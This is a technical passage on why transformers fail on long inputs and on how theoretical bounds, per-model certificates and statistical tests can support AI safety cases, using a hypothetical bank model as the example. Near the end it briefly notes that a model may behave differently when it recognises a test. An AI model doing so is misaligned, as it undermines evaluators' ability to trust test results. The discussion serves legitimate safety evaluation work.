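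A larger $H$ makes attention more selective, so the output depends on fewer tokens and settles more slowly as the input grows. For normally distributed tokens, the predicted error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+2H^2)}$, and simulations in four dimensions agree closely. Halving the error takes 4 times as many tokens when $H$ is near zero, 16 times as many when it is 1, and 1,024 times as many when it is 2. The theorem for a broader class of distributions is much looser. It replaces $2H^2$ with $64H^2$, so at $H=1$ it guarantees a halving only after $2^{66}$ times as many tokens.

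Bohbot and colleagues also tested a trained model, BigBird, on sorting scientific papers into 11 categories. With full attention, its accuracy was 86.4%. When each position could attend only to a random quarter of the tokens, accuracy was 84.5%, and raising the share to half added 0.7 points. Most of a paper is redundant for this task. A model looking for one sentence couldn't tolerate the quarter restriction, since at each step a given position would miss any particular token about three times in four. These results explain why a long input may add little to a general judgement, but not why a model overlooks a single fact.

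### Unfamiliar positions

A model trained only on 4,000-token inputs has never had to relate two tokens 50,000 places apart. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) describes how longer inputs combine tokens with position numbers, or distances between positions, that didn't occur in training.

One remedy, positional skip-wise training, changes the position numbers of tokens in short training examples. Suppose the training text has 1,000 tokens and the target length is 32,000. The procedure splits the text at a random point, perhaps after 400 tokens. It might then number the first part from 3,000 to 3,399 and the second from 20,400 to 20,999. The model trains on distances of more than 17,000 positions between the two parts while reading only 1,000 tokens.

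Training a model on longer distances between tokens, without adding competing tokens, helps diagnose why it fails on long inputs. If the model then succeeds on real long inputs, unfamiliar distances were probably the main obstacle. If it still fails, the number of tokens or the task itself is a more likely cause.

Position coupling gives matching tokens the same position number. To reverse a string of four letters, the input gets the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the reversed copy gets 4, 3, 2, 1. The model can then find each letter by matching numbers, whatever the string's length. According to Golowich and colleagues, transformers trained this way can add numbers many times longer than those in training. The network still has to spread its attention over all the digits, so dilution alone can't have caused the earlier failures on long sums.

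Coupling requires someone to know in advance which tokens match, and this is rarely possible for ordinary text. Golowich and colleagues therefore also train models to predict the position numbers, which extends the method to tasks where the right numbering depends on the input.

An idealised attention head can provably handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if each prediction depends on a fixed, small number of earlier tokens. The proof assumes that these relevant tokens are close together and that the rest are independent background noise. Position coupling removes the need for the relevant tokens to be close together. In experiments on synthetic tasks, length generalisation improved steadily as the number of relevant tokens fell.

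### Rules that fit only short inputs

A model may also learn a rule that works at the training lengths but fails at longer ones. The toy model from the first section fails from 106 tokens on with a cut-off of 0.990, but works up to 1,999 tokens with a cut-off of 0.999. Both cut-offs give correct results on every string of up to 100 tokens, so even perfect training data of that length would not favour one over the other.

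Trained models show a similar pattern on addition. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, report that Nogueira and colleagues (2021) trained models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers. None of the models, whatever their size, could add 20-digit numbers. Training on longer examples helped. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers, although adding data beyond a certain point made little difference.

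Such improvements have limits. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on lengths up to 50 worked up to 150, and models trained on lengths up to 40 worked up to 500, but they note that performance always degraded eventually as length increased. The content of the strings matters too. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, models trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones that contain repeated passages. The copying failures that Meyer and colleagues observed may be of the same kind.

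### How long the training examples have to be

Training data can guarantee length generalisation only if, for every wrong rule the model could learn, they include an input on which that rule fails. Theorists therefore look for a length $N$ such that any two transformers of a given kind that agree on all inputs up to length $N$ also agree, at least approximately, on all longer ones. If such an $N$ exists, a model of that kind that fits every example up to length $N$ will also be correct, at least approximately, on longer inputs.

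*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that a sufficient length exists for a large class of tasks, given an idealised learner that prefers simple solutions, but it doesn't give that length. The transformers it studies also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which removes much of the competition described above.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives formulas for the bounds for one- and two-layer transformers. It shows that, given two models and any long input, there is a short input on which each model behaves almost as it does on the long one. For instance, if a head only averages the symbols it reads, a million tokens with 60% ones have the same effect as ten tokens with six ones. Two models that agree on the short input must therefore nearly agree on the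 long one.

For one layer with limited precision, a sufficient length is, up to a constant factor,

$$\max\!\left(2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{W^2P^7|V|^6\tau^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. $W$ measures the size of the weights, $P$ is the period after which the positional encoding repeats, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $\tau$ is the range of local positional information, and $\eta$ is the permitted error. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor $|V|^6$ alone is $10^{30}$.

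The formula for two layers grows exponentially with the size of some of the weights. Neither formula is a realistic guide to training a language model, but the experiments support the qualitative trend. Izzo and colleagues trained small models on inputs up to various lengths and tested them on longer ones. The error levelled off as the test inputs grew, at a lower value for models trained on longer inputs.

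Yang and colleagues prove that no such formula exists for general transformers with two or more layers if attention isn't restricted to fixed precision. The proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns, such as $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$. They construct a transformer that accepts a string only if its letter counts encode a solution to a given equation. A second transformer rejects every string, so the two differ only if the equation has a solution.

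No algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the two models. If one could, a computer could check every string up to that length and find out whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all of them. A sufficient length still exists for any particular limit on model size.

With fixed precision throughout, one can calculate a sufficient length, but it grows exponentially with the model's precision, width and depth. Yang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with $p$-bit numbers can accept exactly those strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. If $p$ is 16, the model rejects every string shorter than 65,536 letters, and no amount of shorter data can distinguish it from one that rejects every string.

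These results don't contradict the formulas for one and two layers, because Izzo and colleagues require the small network inside each layer to respond smoothly to changes in its input. This excludes the abrupt changes in output that the equation-checking transformer seems to depend on.

### Many short examples or a few long ones

The earlier results assume that the learner sees every possible input up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) drops this assumption and calculates how many random examples the learner needs and how long they must be. It covers transformers of any depth with fixed precision and no positional encodings, and extends the theory to heads that attend only to nearby tokens.

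With this kind of rounding, the information a model stores about its input can change only a limited number of times and never returns to an earlier state. Suppose one model checks for an a followed later by a b, and a second model also requires another a after the b. The two can differ only on strings that contain an a followed later by a b. If the longest possible chain of changes has $C$ steps, two models that agree on all strings up to length $C$ agree on every string.

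Random strings of length $C$ rarely go through the whole chain. With an alphabet of $s$ letters, the theory guarantees only that each letter has at least a $1/s$ chance of advancing the chain. For two letters and a chain of 15 steps, the guaranteed chance that a string goes through the whole chain, and so is informative, is 1 in 32,768 for a 15-letter string and 57% for a 30-letter string. Doubling the length reduces the number of examples the theory requires by a factor of almost 19,000. Doubling it again reduces the number by less than half, too little to offset the extra length of the strings.

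In one experiment, the model had to decide whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. If the letters are equally likely, a 15-letter string contains them all about three times in a million, but a 50-letter string does so about 60% of the time. A model trained on 15-letter strings would therefore almost never see a positive example. Tests at five times the training length showed the predicted pattern on this task and two others. For the same total number of training tokens, training on fewer but longer strings often worked better. The results covered only runs in which the model fitted its training data perfectly.

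The required length and number of examples depended on the complexity of the task, but relatively little on the size of the trained model. This is consistent with the theory's idealised learner, which picks at random among all weight settings that fit the data. Such a learner tends to find simple rules because more settings produce them.

Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet give realistic numbers for specific models. They give two upper limits for $C$, and the smaller one applies. With 16-bit numbers, heads of 128 coordinates, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first limit is above $10^{621}$. The second is above $10^{124}$, even if a constant that depends on the number format is set to 1.

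| Result | Transformers covered | Training length that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* | Any depth, scores scaled by $\ln n$ | Finite but unspecified |
| Izzo and colleagues, one layer | Limited precision | Exponential in precision divided by the score gap, polynomial in the rest |
| Izzo and colleagues, two layers | Exact numbers, smooth layers | Exponential in the size of some weights |
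| Yang and colleagues, fixed precision | Any depth | Exponential in model size |
| Yang and colleagues, finer precision in attention | Two or more layers | No computable formula |
| Henry and colleagues | Any depth, fixed precision, no positional encodings | Proportional to $C$ times the alphabet size, given enough examples |

These are also worst-case bounds. They give a training length that is enough to exclude every alternative rule, including rules that training would hardly ever produce. If a bound is loose, much shorter examples may be enough. The exponential and uncomputable cases show that some tasks defeat any guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary retrieval is one of them. Yang and colleagues offer their results as one reason for the failures seen in practice. To establish this for a particular failure, one would have to show that the model had adopted a rule its training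 data couldn't exclude.

### Distractors and the position of the evidence

A few misleading tokens can draw more attention away from the relevant token than a great deal of neutral text. If the relevant token's attention score is 13.8 higher than that of ordinary filler, it gets 99.9% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt and still gets 50% at a million tokens. But if ten filler tokens in the 1,000-token prompt are replaced with decoys that score only 1 below the relevant token, each decoy gets 37% as much weight as the relevant token, whose share drops to 21%.

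The effect of a fixed number of decoys hardly depends on length. But longer documents usually contain more decoys, which are names, dates and claims that resemble the right one. An experimenter can separate the effects of length and decoys by adding neutral text while keeping the number of decoys constant, and then adding decoys while keeping the length constant.

The sums tested by Du and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison, although the lengths and kinds of filler differ. Llama's accuracy fell by 59 points within about 7,000 tokens when the filler was essays, and by 35 points with 7,500 masked tokens, so visible text seems to account for about 24 of the 59 points. At 30,000 tokens, visible spaces lowered accuracy no more than masked tokens did, so the content of the essays may matter more than their presence.

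The position of the supporting sentence can affect a model's performance even when the length and the filler stay the same. In the BABILong tests reported in *General Decision Models*, all three models did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle. A transformer's structure could contribute to this. Suppose that two layers each average all the tokens up to the current position. In the first layer, the first token enters every average, while a token in the middle enters only the averages from its own position onward. The second layer averages those averages, so in a million-token prompt the first token has about 21 times as much influence on the final vector as the middle one.

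If other heads favour recent tokens, as some positional encodings encourage, the middle has the least influence. This matches the observed pattern, but a trained model doesn't have to average evenly. The pattern may instead arise because the relevant sentence appeared near the beginning or end more often in the training data. One could test this by training two copies of a model, one with evidence spread evenly over all positions and one with evidence mainly near the beginning and end.

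Du and colleagues varied the position of the filler. On the sums, putting spaces before the evidence hurt Llama's performance much less than putting the same number between the evidence and the question. For this model, the distance between the evidence and the question mattered more than their distance from the start of the input.

### Dividing the gap

An experimenter can try to divide the gap between a proven horizon and a measured effective length among these causes. The method is to measure the effective length, change one factor, and measure again with the same questions and pass mark. The change in effective length shows how much that factor limits the model under those conditions.

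The toy model gives one example of such results. Its task is to detect a single 0 in a string of 1s, and it initially uses three decimal places, a cut-off of 0.990 and equal attention scores.

| Change | Effective length |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Four decimal places | 100 |
| Cut-off of 0.999 | 1,999 |
| Four decimal places and a cut-off of 0.9999 | 19,999 |
| Score advantage of 5 for the 0 | About 15,500 |

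Higher precision alone makes the toy model slightly worse, because its old cut-off relied on rounding. A better cut-off alone takes it almost to its horizon of 2,000. Changing both adds far more than the two separate effects combined, so the factors don't have fixed shares of the gap. An experiment that changes one factor at a time can miss a cause that matters in combination with another, but testing changes in pairs would reveal it.

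Experimenters have carried out some of these tests on real models, though rarely with effective length as the outcome:

- **Precision.** Barbero and colleagues didn't compare accuracy across number formats, and the coarsely rounded models of Guo and colleagues also used a different positional method.
- **Task.** Schnabel and colleagues asked different questions about similar collections of reviews and found large differences in accuracy. Yen and colleagues gave the same models several kinds of task at matched input lengths.
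- **Training length.** Izzo and colleagues and Henry and colleagues varied it systematically, but only in small models on artificial tasks. The comparison between ProLong and Llama 3.1 is closer to practical use, though the two models differ in more than the length of their training texts.
- **Score scaling.** Pasten and colleagues added logarithmic scaling to existing models and found that they reacted more to small edits. They didn't establish whether the models became accurate at greater lengths. Bruno and colleagues list several scaling methods without testing them.
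- **Distractors.** Du and colleagues compared essays, spaces and masked tokens on the same problems, up to 30,000 tokens. This is the most complete set of controls, but the detailed results come from two small models.

Because these results come from different models and tasks, they can't be added up to explain a single gap. An experimenter could vary all five factors in an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Changing the precision, task or distractors requires no retraining, so the experimenter could test these first, in every combination, on the same weights. A model trained without score scaling may need further training before it can benefit from it. Varying the training length would take the most compute, since each setting requires another trained model.

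## What loose bounds can show in a safety argument

Suppose a bank wants a language model to answer questions about customers' complaints. The record of one complaint can run to 500,000 tokens, and a rule at the top forbids promising a refund without a manager's approval. Before the bank uses the model, it needs good reason to expect that the model will follow the rule. That reason could come from theorems, test results, or both.

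### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Other industries, including car-making and healthcare, have since adopted them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that showing an AI system is safe takes a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

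*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described safety cases as a way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on tasks, continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and described a safety review before a model moves to each new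 stage of use.

Safety engineers have objected to how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of this work treats a system as safe because the developer found no problem at release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which generative and agentic AI systems lack.

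A theorem about transformers can serve as evidence in a safety case, but whoever makes the case has to show that the deployed model meets the theorem's assumptions and that the theorem's conclusion supports the claim at the input lengths in use. The bank might want to make three claims about its model, and a loose upper bound is not enough to support any of them.

### "Text this far back cannot affect the answer"

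The record contains an old email, just below the rule, that the bank considers unreliable. The question comes almost 500,000 tokens later, and the bank wants to claim that the email can't affect the answer.

Supporting this claim requires an upper bound showing that the email's influence at 500,000 tokens is too small to change the model's choice. For a 32-layer transformer, the sensitivity bound with its constant set to 1 falls below 1 only beyond about $10^{68}$ tokens. At a million tokens, the bound is still larger than any possible change in a score, so it does not help the bank support the claim.

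A much tighter bound on single tokens might not be enough either, because an email contains many tokens. In the hypothetical one-layer model with a spread of 10, no single token can change the output by 0.1 once the prompt exceeds 220,000 tokens. Changing a 1,000-token email can have up to 1,000 times the effect of changing one token, so the horizon for the whole email is about 220 million tokens.

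The phrase "this far back" is also misleading, because the sensitivity bound depends on the length of the whole prompt and is the same for a token at the start as for one near the end. In the transformer that attains the bound, the first token has the most influence.

The bank also couldn't rule out the email's influence by citing tests in which the model failed to find facts in it, because a model can fail to use a text properly and still be affected by it. When Du and colleagues inserted thousands of blank spaces into a problem, accuracy fell sharply even though the spaces contained no facts.

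If the bank wants the email to have no effect, it can delete the email before the model reads the record. The claim then depends on the software that deletes it, which is much easier to check than 32 layers of attention.

### "The model will apply the rule at the top"

This claim is about success, which an upper bound can't establish, however tight it is. The bank needs a lower bound on how often the model answers correctly.

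Bounds on information concern only whether information about the rule can reach the answer. To follow the rule, the model also has to recognise a customer's message as a refund request, even if the word "refund" never appears, and keep to the rule when later parts of the record suggest an exception.

The rule also has to hold for every answer. If the model had a 99.9% chance of following it in each answer, independently of the others, the chance of no breach in 1,000 answers would be 37%.

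The bank could change the system so that the safety argument needs a weaker claim. It could repeat the rule next to each question, or have an ordinary program hold back any message that promises a refund without a recorded approval. With the program in place, the argument would depend mostly on how reliably the program recognises such promises, and much less on what the model does with token 1 of 500,000.

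### "The model failed, so it is incapable"

The bank may also want to show that the model can't do something harmful, such as piecing together a customer's medical condition from details scattered through the record. Testers asked the model to do this, and it failed.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents a template for one, and *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, applies it to offensive cyber capabilities. When AISI announced its work on safety cases, it considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the capabilities those risks require. This argument gets weaker as models improve.

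A model's success rate with one prompt is only a lower limit on what it could achieve with a better one. Gemini 1.5 did better on long strings of ones after a hint, and models solved far more deep sorting puzzles with an exact solver. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do a task therefore needs evidence that better prompts, further training and the tools a user could add would not help. The testers must also try at least as hard as someone who wanted the model to succeed.

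Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of the cyber template. Its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why failures in the tests imply failure elsewhere.

A theorem could in principle fill the gap, because it can cover every prompt and every possible set of weights. Peng and colleagues' result on two-fact questions does this for a single attention layer. But the argument doesn't extend to models with several layers, and a model with tools could look up the facts one at a time.

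### What a loose bound does establish

Some failure is certain for texts longer than the bound. For Pythia-1B, the counting bound is about 2,230 tokens per prompt vector. Neither a different optimiser nor further training can make every 3,000-token text accessible from a single vector of the same size, range and precision. If a product depended on storing arbitrary texts of that length in one vector, its designers could reject the plan without running an experiment.

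A loose bound can also refute a claim of unlimited input length. Suppose a vendor advertises a transformer that does exact arithmetic on inputs of any length in a single response. If the model meets the assumptions of Qiao and colleagues' theorem, including a fixed margin at every step, the advertisement is false, even if the failure begins only at $10^{68}$ tokens. The theorem does not refute a claim about a million tokens.

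The formula for a bound shows which way each variable moves the limit, and by how much. The counting bound depends only logarithmically on precision, so a designer whose model has reached it would gain far more from longer vectors than from finer rounding. Well below the limit, performance can respond differently to these variables, as in the toy model, where more precision slightly reduced the effective length.

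Finally, a bound can help check other people's results. Suppose someone reports that one Pythia-1B vector reproduced a randomly chosen string of 5,000 tokens. The counting bound implies that fewer than one in $10^{13{,}000}$ such strings are accessible, which is a good reason to look for a mistake. Perhaps the text reached the model by another route, or the software stored the vector at higher precision. The refined versions of the bound would make this check stricter, but they need more assumptions.

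### A certificate for one model and one text

A theorem for all transformers has to allow for the worst possible weights and the worst possible prompt. A developer with a particular model can measure its weights and may know most of the prompt in advance. This information can tighten a bound considerably.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses worst-case bounds. The algorithm takes a trained model, a fixed text at the start of the prompt and a fixed last token. Between the fixed text and the last token is a free text, which can be anything up to a given length. The paper defines the fixed text as overwhelming the model if, under greedy decoding, the model's next token is the same for every possible free text.

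The algorithm first calculates an upper limit on the worst-case deviation, $W$, which is the largest amount by which any next-token score can differ between two allowed prompts. Then it runs the model on a single allowed prompt and records the margin between the top two scores. The fixed text provably overwhelms the model if

$$W < \frac{\text{margin}}{2}$$

Suppose the top two scores on the sample prompt are 9 and 6, and $W$ is at most 1.4. With any other free text, the leading token scores at least 7.6 and every other token at most 7.4, so the choice can't change. One sample is enough because $W$ covers every pair of prompts.

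Most of the work lies in finding an upper limit for $W$. The algorithm calculates the highest and lowest attention score that each position could have, and from these the largest share of attention that the free text could get:

$$\frac{A_{\text{free}}}{A_{\text{fixed}}+A_{\text{free}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{free}}$ is the largest possible sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the free tokens, and $A_{\text{fixed}}$ is the smallest possible sum over the fixed tokens. With 500 fixed tokens that score at least 0 and 30 free tokens that score at most 1, the free tokens get no more than 14% of the attention. If the free tokens could score up to 4, the limit would be 77%, and a certificate would be much harder to obtain.

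The algorithm turns this share into a limit on how far the head's output can move. It adds limits for the rest of the layer, including the effect of the free text on normalisation, and multiplies the total by the largest factor by which the final table of token scores can magnify a difference. It then returns either "Overwhelmed" or "Inconclusive". The free text may not matter even when the result is "Inconclusive", because the calculated limit on $W$ may be much higher than the true value.

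This kind of certificate would be far more useful to the bank than the general bound. If the email were the free text and everything else were fixed, it would prove that no wording of the email could change the next token. The same certificate would show a failure if the rule were in the free text, because it would prove that the rule has no effect on the next token. Stambler and colleagues give a programming example with two versions of some code, one where the line that sets `a` comes before the line that uses it, and one where the order is reversed. If a model provably gives the same output for both, its output doesn't depend on whether `a` is set before it is used.

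A certificate can also support an argument that a model is unable to do something. In this case, the fixed text is a problem and the free text is instructions placed after it. If the model is overwhelmed and its one-token answer is wrong, no instructions within the given length can correct that answer.

The cost of the algorithm grows, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

$$n_{\text{fix}}^2+n_{\text{free}}^3$$

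where $n_{\text{fix}}$ and $n_{\text{free}}$ are the lengths of the two texts. For a record with 499,000 fixed tokens and 1,000 free ones, this is about $2.5\times10^{11}$. With the two lengths swapped, it is about $1.2\times10^{17}$, or 500,000 times as much. The method therefore suits a long known text with a short unknown passage.

### What the experiments certified

Stambler and colleagues tested a one-layer model with 512 coordinates per vector that they had trained on AG News, a collection of news articles. The fixed texts had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random tokens, news sentences, or the phrase "what is it" repeated many times. The last token was always a question mark.

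The free text was much more restricted than in the general algorithm. It could be any reordering of one passage, either a quotation from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. A second algorithm for this restricted problem gives tighter limits because reordering the words leaves the normalisation unchanged. It certified some combinations of fixed text and passage. The *Hamlet* passage has 24 words and more than $10^{21}$ different orders, too many to check one by one. But the experiments did not certify that the model would ignore a different passage.

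The calculated limit on $W$ stayed roughly flat until it dropped sharply at about 180 tokens and again at around 350. These drops may come from the method of calculation rather than a sudden change in the model.

Each certificate covers only one generated token. Since that token is the same for every free text, the algorithm can add it to the fixed text and try to certify the next one. For *Hamlet* with random or repetitive fixed text, the limit on $W$ stayed mostly constant as the model generated more tokens. With news sentences and the longer free passage, the limit rose after a few tokens and the algorithm could no longer certify the output.

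The tested model differs from ordinary language models in its attention and normalisation as well as its depth. Every position can attend to the whole prompt, including later tokens. As the paper defines normalisation, the model calculates a mean and variance for each coordinate across all the tokens in the prompt, whereas standard layer normalisation calculates them across the coordinates of each token's vector separately. With the standard method, the free text couldn't affect how a single-layer model normalises the fixed tokens' embeddings, so the general algorithm might give tighter limits than it does for the model in the paper.

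### Extending certificates to deeper models

Stambler and colleagues say that their method extends to several layers, but that the resulting bounds are "too loose to be useful in practice". The extension relies on each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer could at most triple a difference, the limit for 32 layers would be $3^{32}$, or about $2\times10^{15}$. If the layers typically magnified differences by 10%, the actual magnification would be a factor of about 21. Measuring each layer's weights doesn't remove this gap, because the worst cases of successive layers may never occur together.

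*BlockCert* (2025) describes another way to combine results from separate layers. It replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler version and records the approximation error, among other things, in a certificate. A theorem checked in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, combines these errors into a bound for the whole model. For TinyLlama, a small language model, the calculation used measured errors, so the result isn't a worst-case bound for every prompt. The rebuilt model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was within about 0.00006 of the original's on a set of stress prompts.

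*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) improves one step of such proofs, the exact treatment of softmax when each attention score is known only to lie within a range. It also reviews the guarantees available for large language models. Some cover a filter around the model, some hold statistically over a range of prompts, and others come from checking the model's actions while it runs. None bounds what the transformer itself computes in the worst case.

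### Proofs that a model succeeds

A safety argument that claims a model will follow a rule needs a lower bound on the model's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such bounds for 151 very small transformers. Each had one layer, one attention head and 32 coordinates per vector, and had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

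There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This gives the model's exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average, but it takes a lot of computation even for such a small task. To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, and then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

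This structure reduces the number of cases to check. For example, the model must be right on the input 50, 12, 31, 7 if it is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 7 and includes at most one other number from that list, such as 50, 12, 12, 7. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs use approximations and assume the worst about whatever they leave out.

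| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof with approximations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| One version with cruder approximations | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Checking the simplified inputs takes about 4 million times less computation and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The last bound is vacuous, since random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The rows differ only in the proof used, so the models are equally accurate in all of them.

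A bound can become loose when parts of a calculation share a variable. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input number. The first part is lowest, at −5, when the number is 3, and the second is lowest, at −4, when it is 60. A quick proof that minimises each part separately gives a lower bound of −9, but the score can't be that low because the number can't be both 3 and 60. The correction for shared variables moves most of the dependence on the number into one part, so the proof no longer has to combine such incompatible cases.

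A similar problem arises when a proof approximates several matrices and then multiplies them. In tests by Gross and colleagues, each approximation error was small, but assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way gave a bound orders of magnitude above the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, though these would not provide certainty.

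*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this connection to assess explanations of how a model works. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a proven limit on performance. Better explanations give tighter limits or shorter proofs, and non-vacuous limits generally require an explanation of the model's internal mechanism.

The bank is a long way from having such a proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2{,}500{,}000}$ possible records of 500,000 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, so average accuracy over all of them would be nearly irrelevant. Gross and colleagues' method can use other distributions, but the bank would have to define mathematically what its records look like and what counts as promising a refund. Even with a proven average of 95.3%, the bank would not know which inputs make up the other 4.7%.

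### The precedent of generalisation bounds

Machine learning already has a long history of true but uninformative bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest counts the models that training could have produced. If $B$ bits are enough to describe the model and the $n$ training examples are independent, then with 95% confidence the error rate on new data exceeds the training error by at most

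$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln 20}{2n}}$$

A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe. If it is trained on 60,000 examples, the formula allows its error rate on new examples to be up to 960 percentage points higher than its error rate in training, although an error rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering that limit to 10 points would require a description of about 1,700 bits.

Neural networks often predicted new data well while bounds like this one were vacuous, so the bounds were not evidence for or against trusting the networks. Researchers got tighter bounds by using more information about the trained network. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated non-vacuous bounds for small image classifiers with the PAC-Bayes method, which measures how far training has moved the weights from a distribution chosen in advance. Gross and colleagues point out that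 PAC-Bayes results tend to be statistical guarantees about a random training procedure, while a compact proof covers one particular trained model.

Testing on held-out examples was always an easier way to estimate how well a network would do on new data. If the developer sets aside 10,000 examples and uses them only to test the finished model, there is just one model to consider, so $B$ is zero. The same formula then gives a limit of 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, whatever the size of the network.

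### What failure-free tests establish

The bank can test its model in the same way. Suppose it draws 300 cases at random from those the model will handle, and the model follows the rule in all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p=1\%$ this chance is 4.9%, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. After $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

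A limit of 1% may be far too high for the bank. If the model answers 100,000 questions a year, the test result is consistent with as many as 1,000 breaches. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires the trials to be independent. If the bank asks 30 questions about each of ten records, and the record largely determines whether the model fails, the bank has closer to ten trials than 300. The limit for ten trials is 26%. The trials must also be cases that were not used to develop the prompt. If the bank adjusts the prompt until all 300 cases pass, the 1% limit no longer holds, and the bank needs a fresh sample.

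The limit holds only for the kind of input that the bank sampled. Tests on 50,000-token records don't give a limit for records of 500,000 tokens, and tests with the rule at the top don't cover a rule in the middle. Even a random sample can miss rare cases. If the model always fails on a type of complaint that makes up 1% of the total, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. The limit also doesn't apply to inputs that someone finds by searching for failures, since those inputs are not a random sample.

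A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models do this during training and to set thresholds that block further progress. Test results apply only to the version tested, so a bank that had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long records would have needed to repeat the tests for Opus 4.7, which did much worse on MRCR.

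Despite these limits, testing can support the claim that the model follows the rule at a stated rate for a stated kind of record. A certificate like that of Stambler and colleagues covers every input in its specified set with no statistical uncertainty, but such certificates have so far been limited to small models and narrow claims. The bank could use tests to estimate how often the model follows the rule and a proof, if one were available, to rule out any influence from a passage that an outsider can rewrite at will.

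### Systems with memory

Certificates and bounds apply to a model with a given input, but many deployed systems also keep notes. Suppose the bank obtains a perfect certificate that the old email can't affect the answer when the model reads the full record. On Monday the model reads the email by itself and writes in a file that the customer has been promised a refund. On Friday it answers a question from a short prompt that includes this note. The email now affects the answer through the note, but the certificate is still true because it only covers the full record as input.

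Deleting the email on Tuesday wouldn't help either, unless the bank also deleted the note. To claim that the email has no influence, the bank would have to trace everything the model wrote after reading it.

Inability arguments have the same weakness, because a proven limit on a single pass doesn't show that an agent built from the same model can't do the task. Qiao and colleagues proved that agents can use external memory to get around the sensitivity bound.

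Memory can make it easier to show that a rule reaches the model, since the software can load the rule into every prompt. The bank then has to show that the file contains the right rule, that the model can't overwrite it, and that the software never leaves it out. It can check all three by inspecting ordinary code and access permissions. The bank still has to test whether the model follows the rule after reading it, with the shorter prompts the system now uses.
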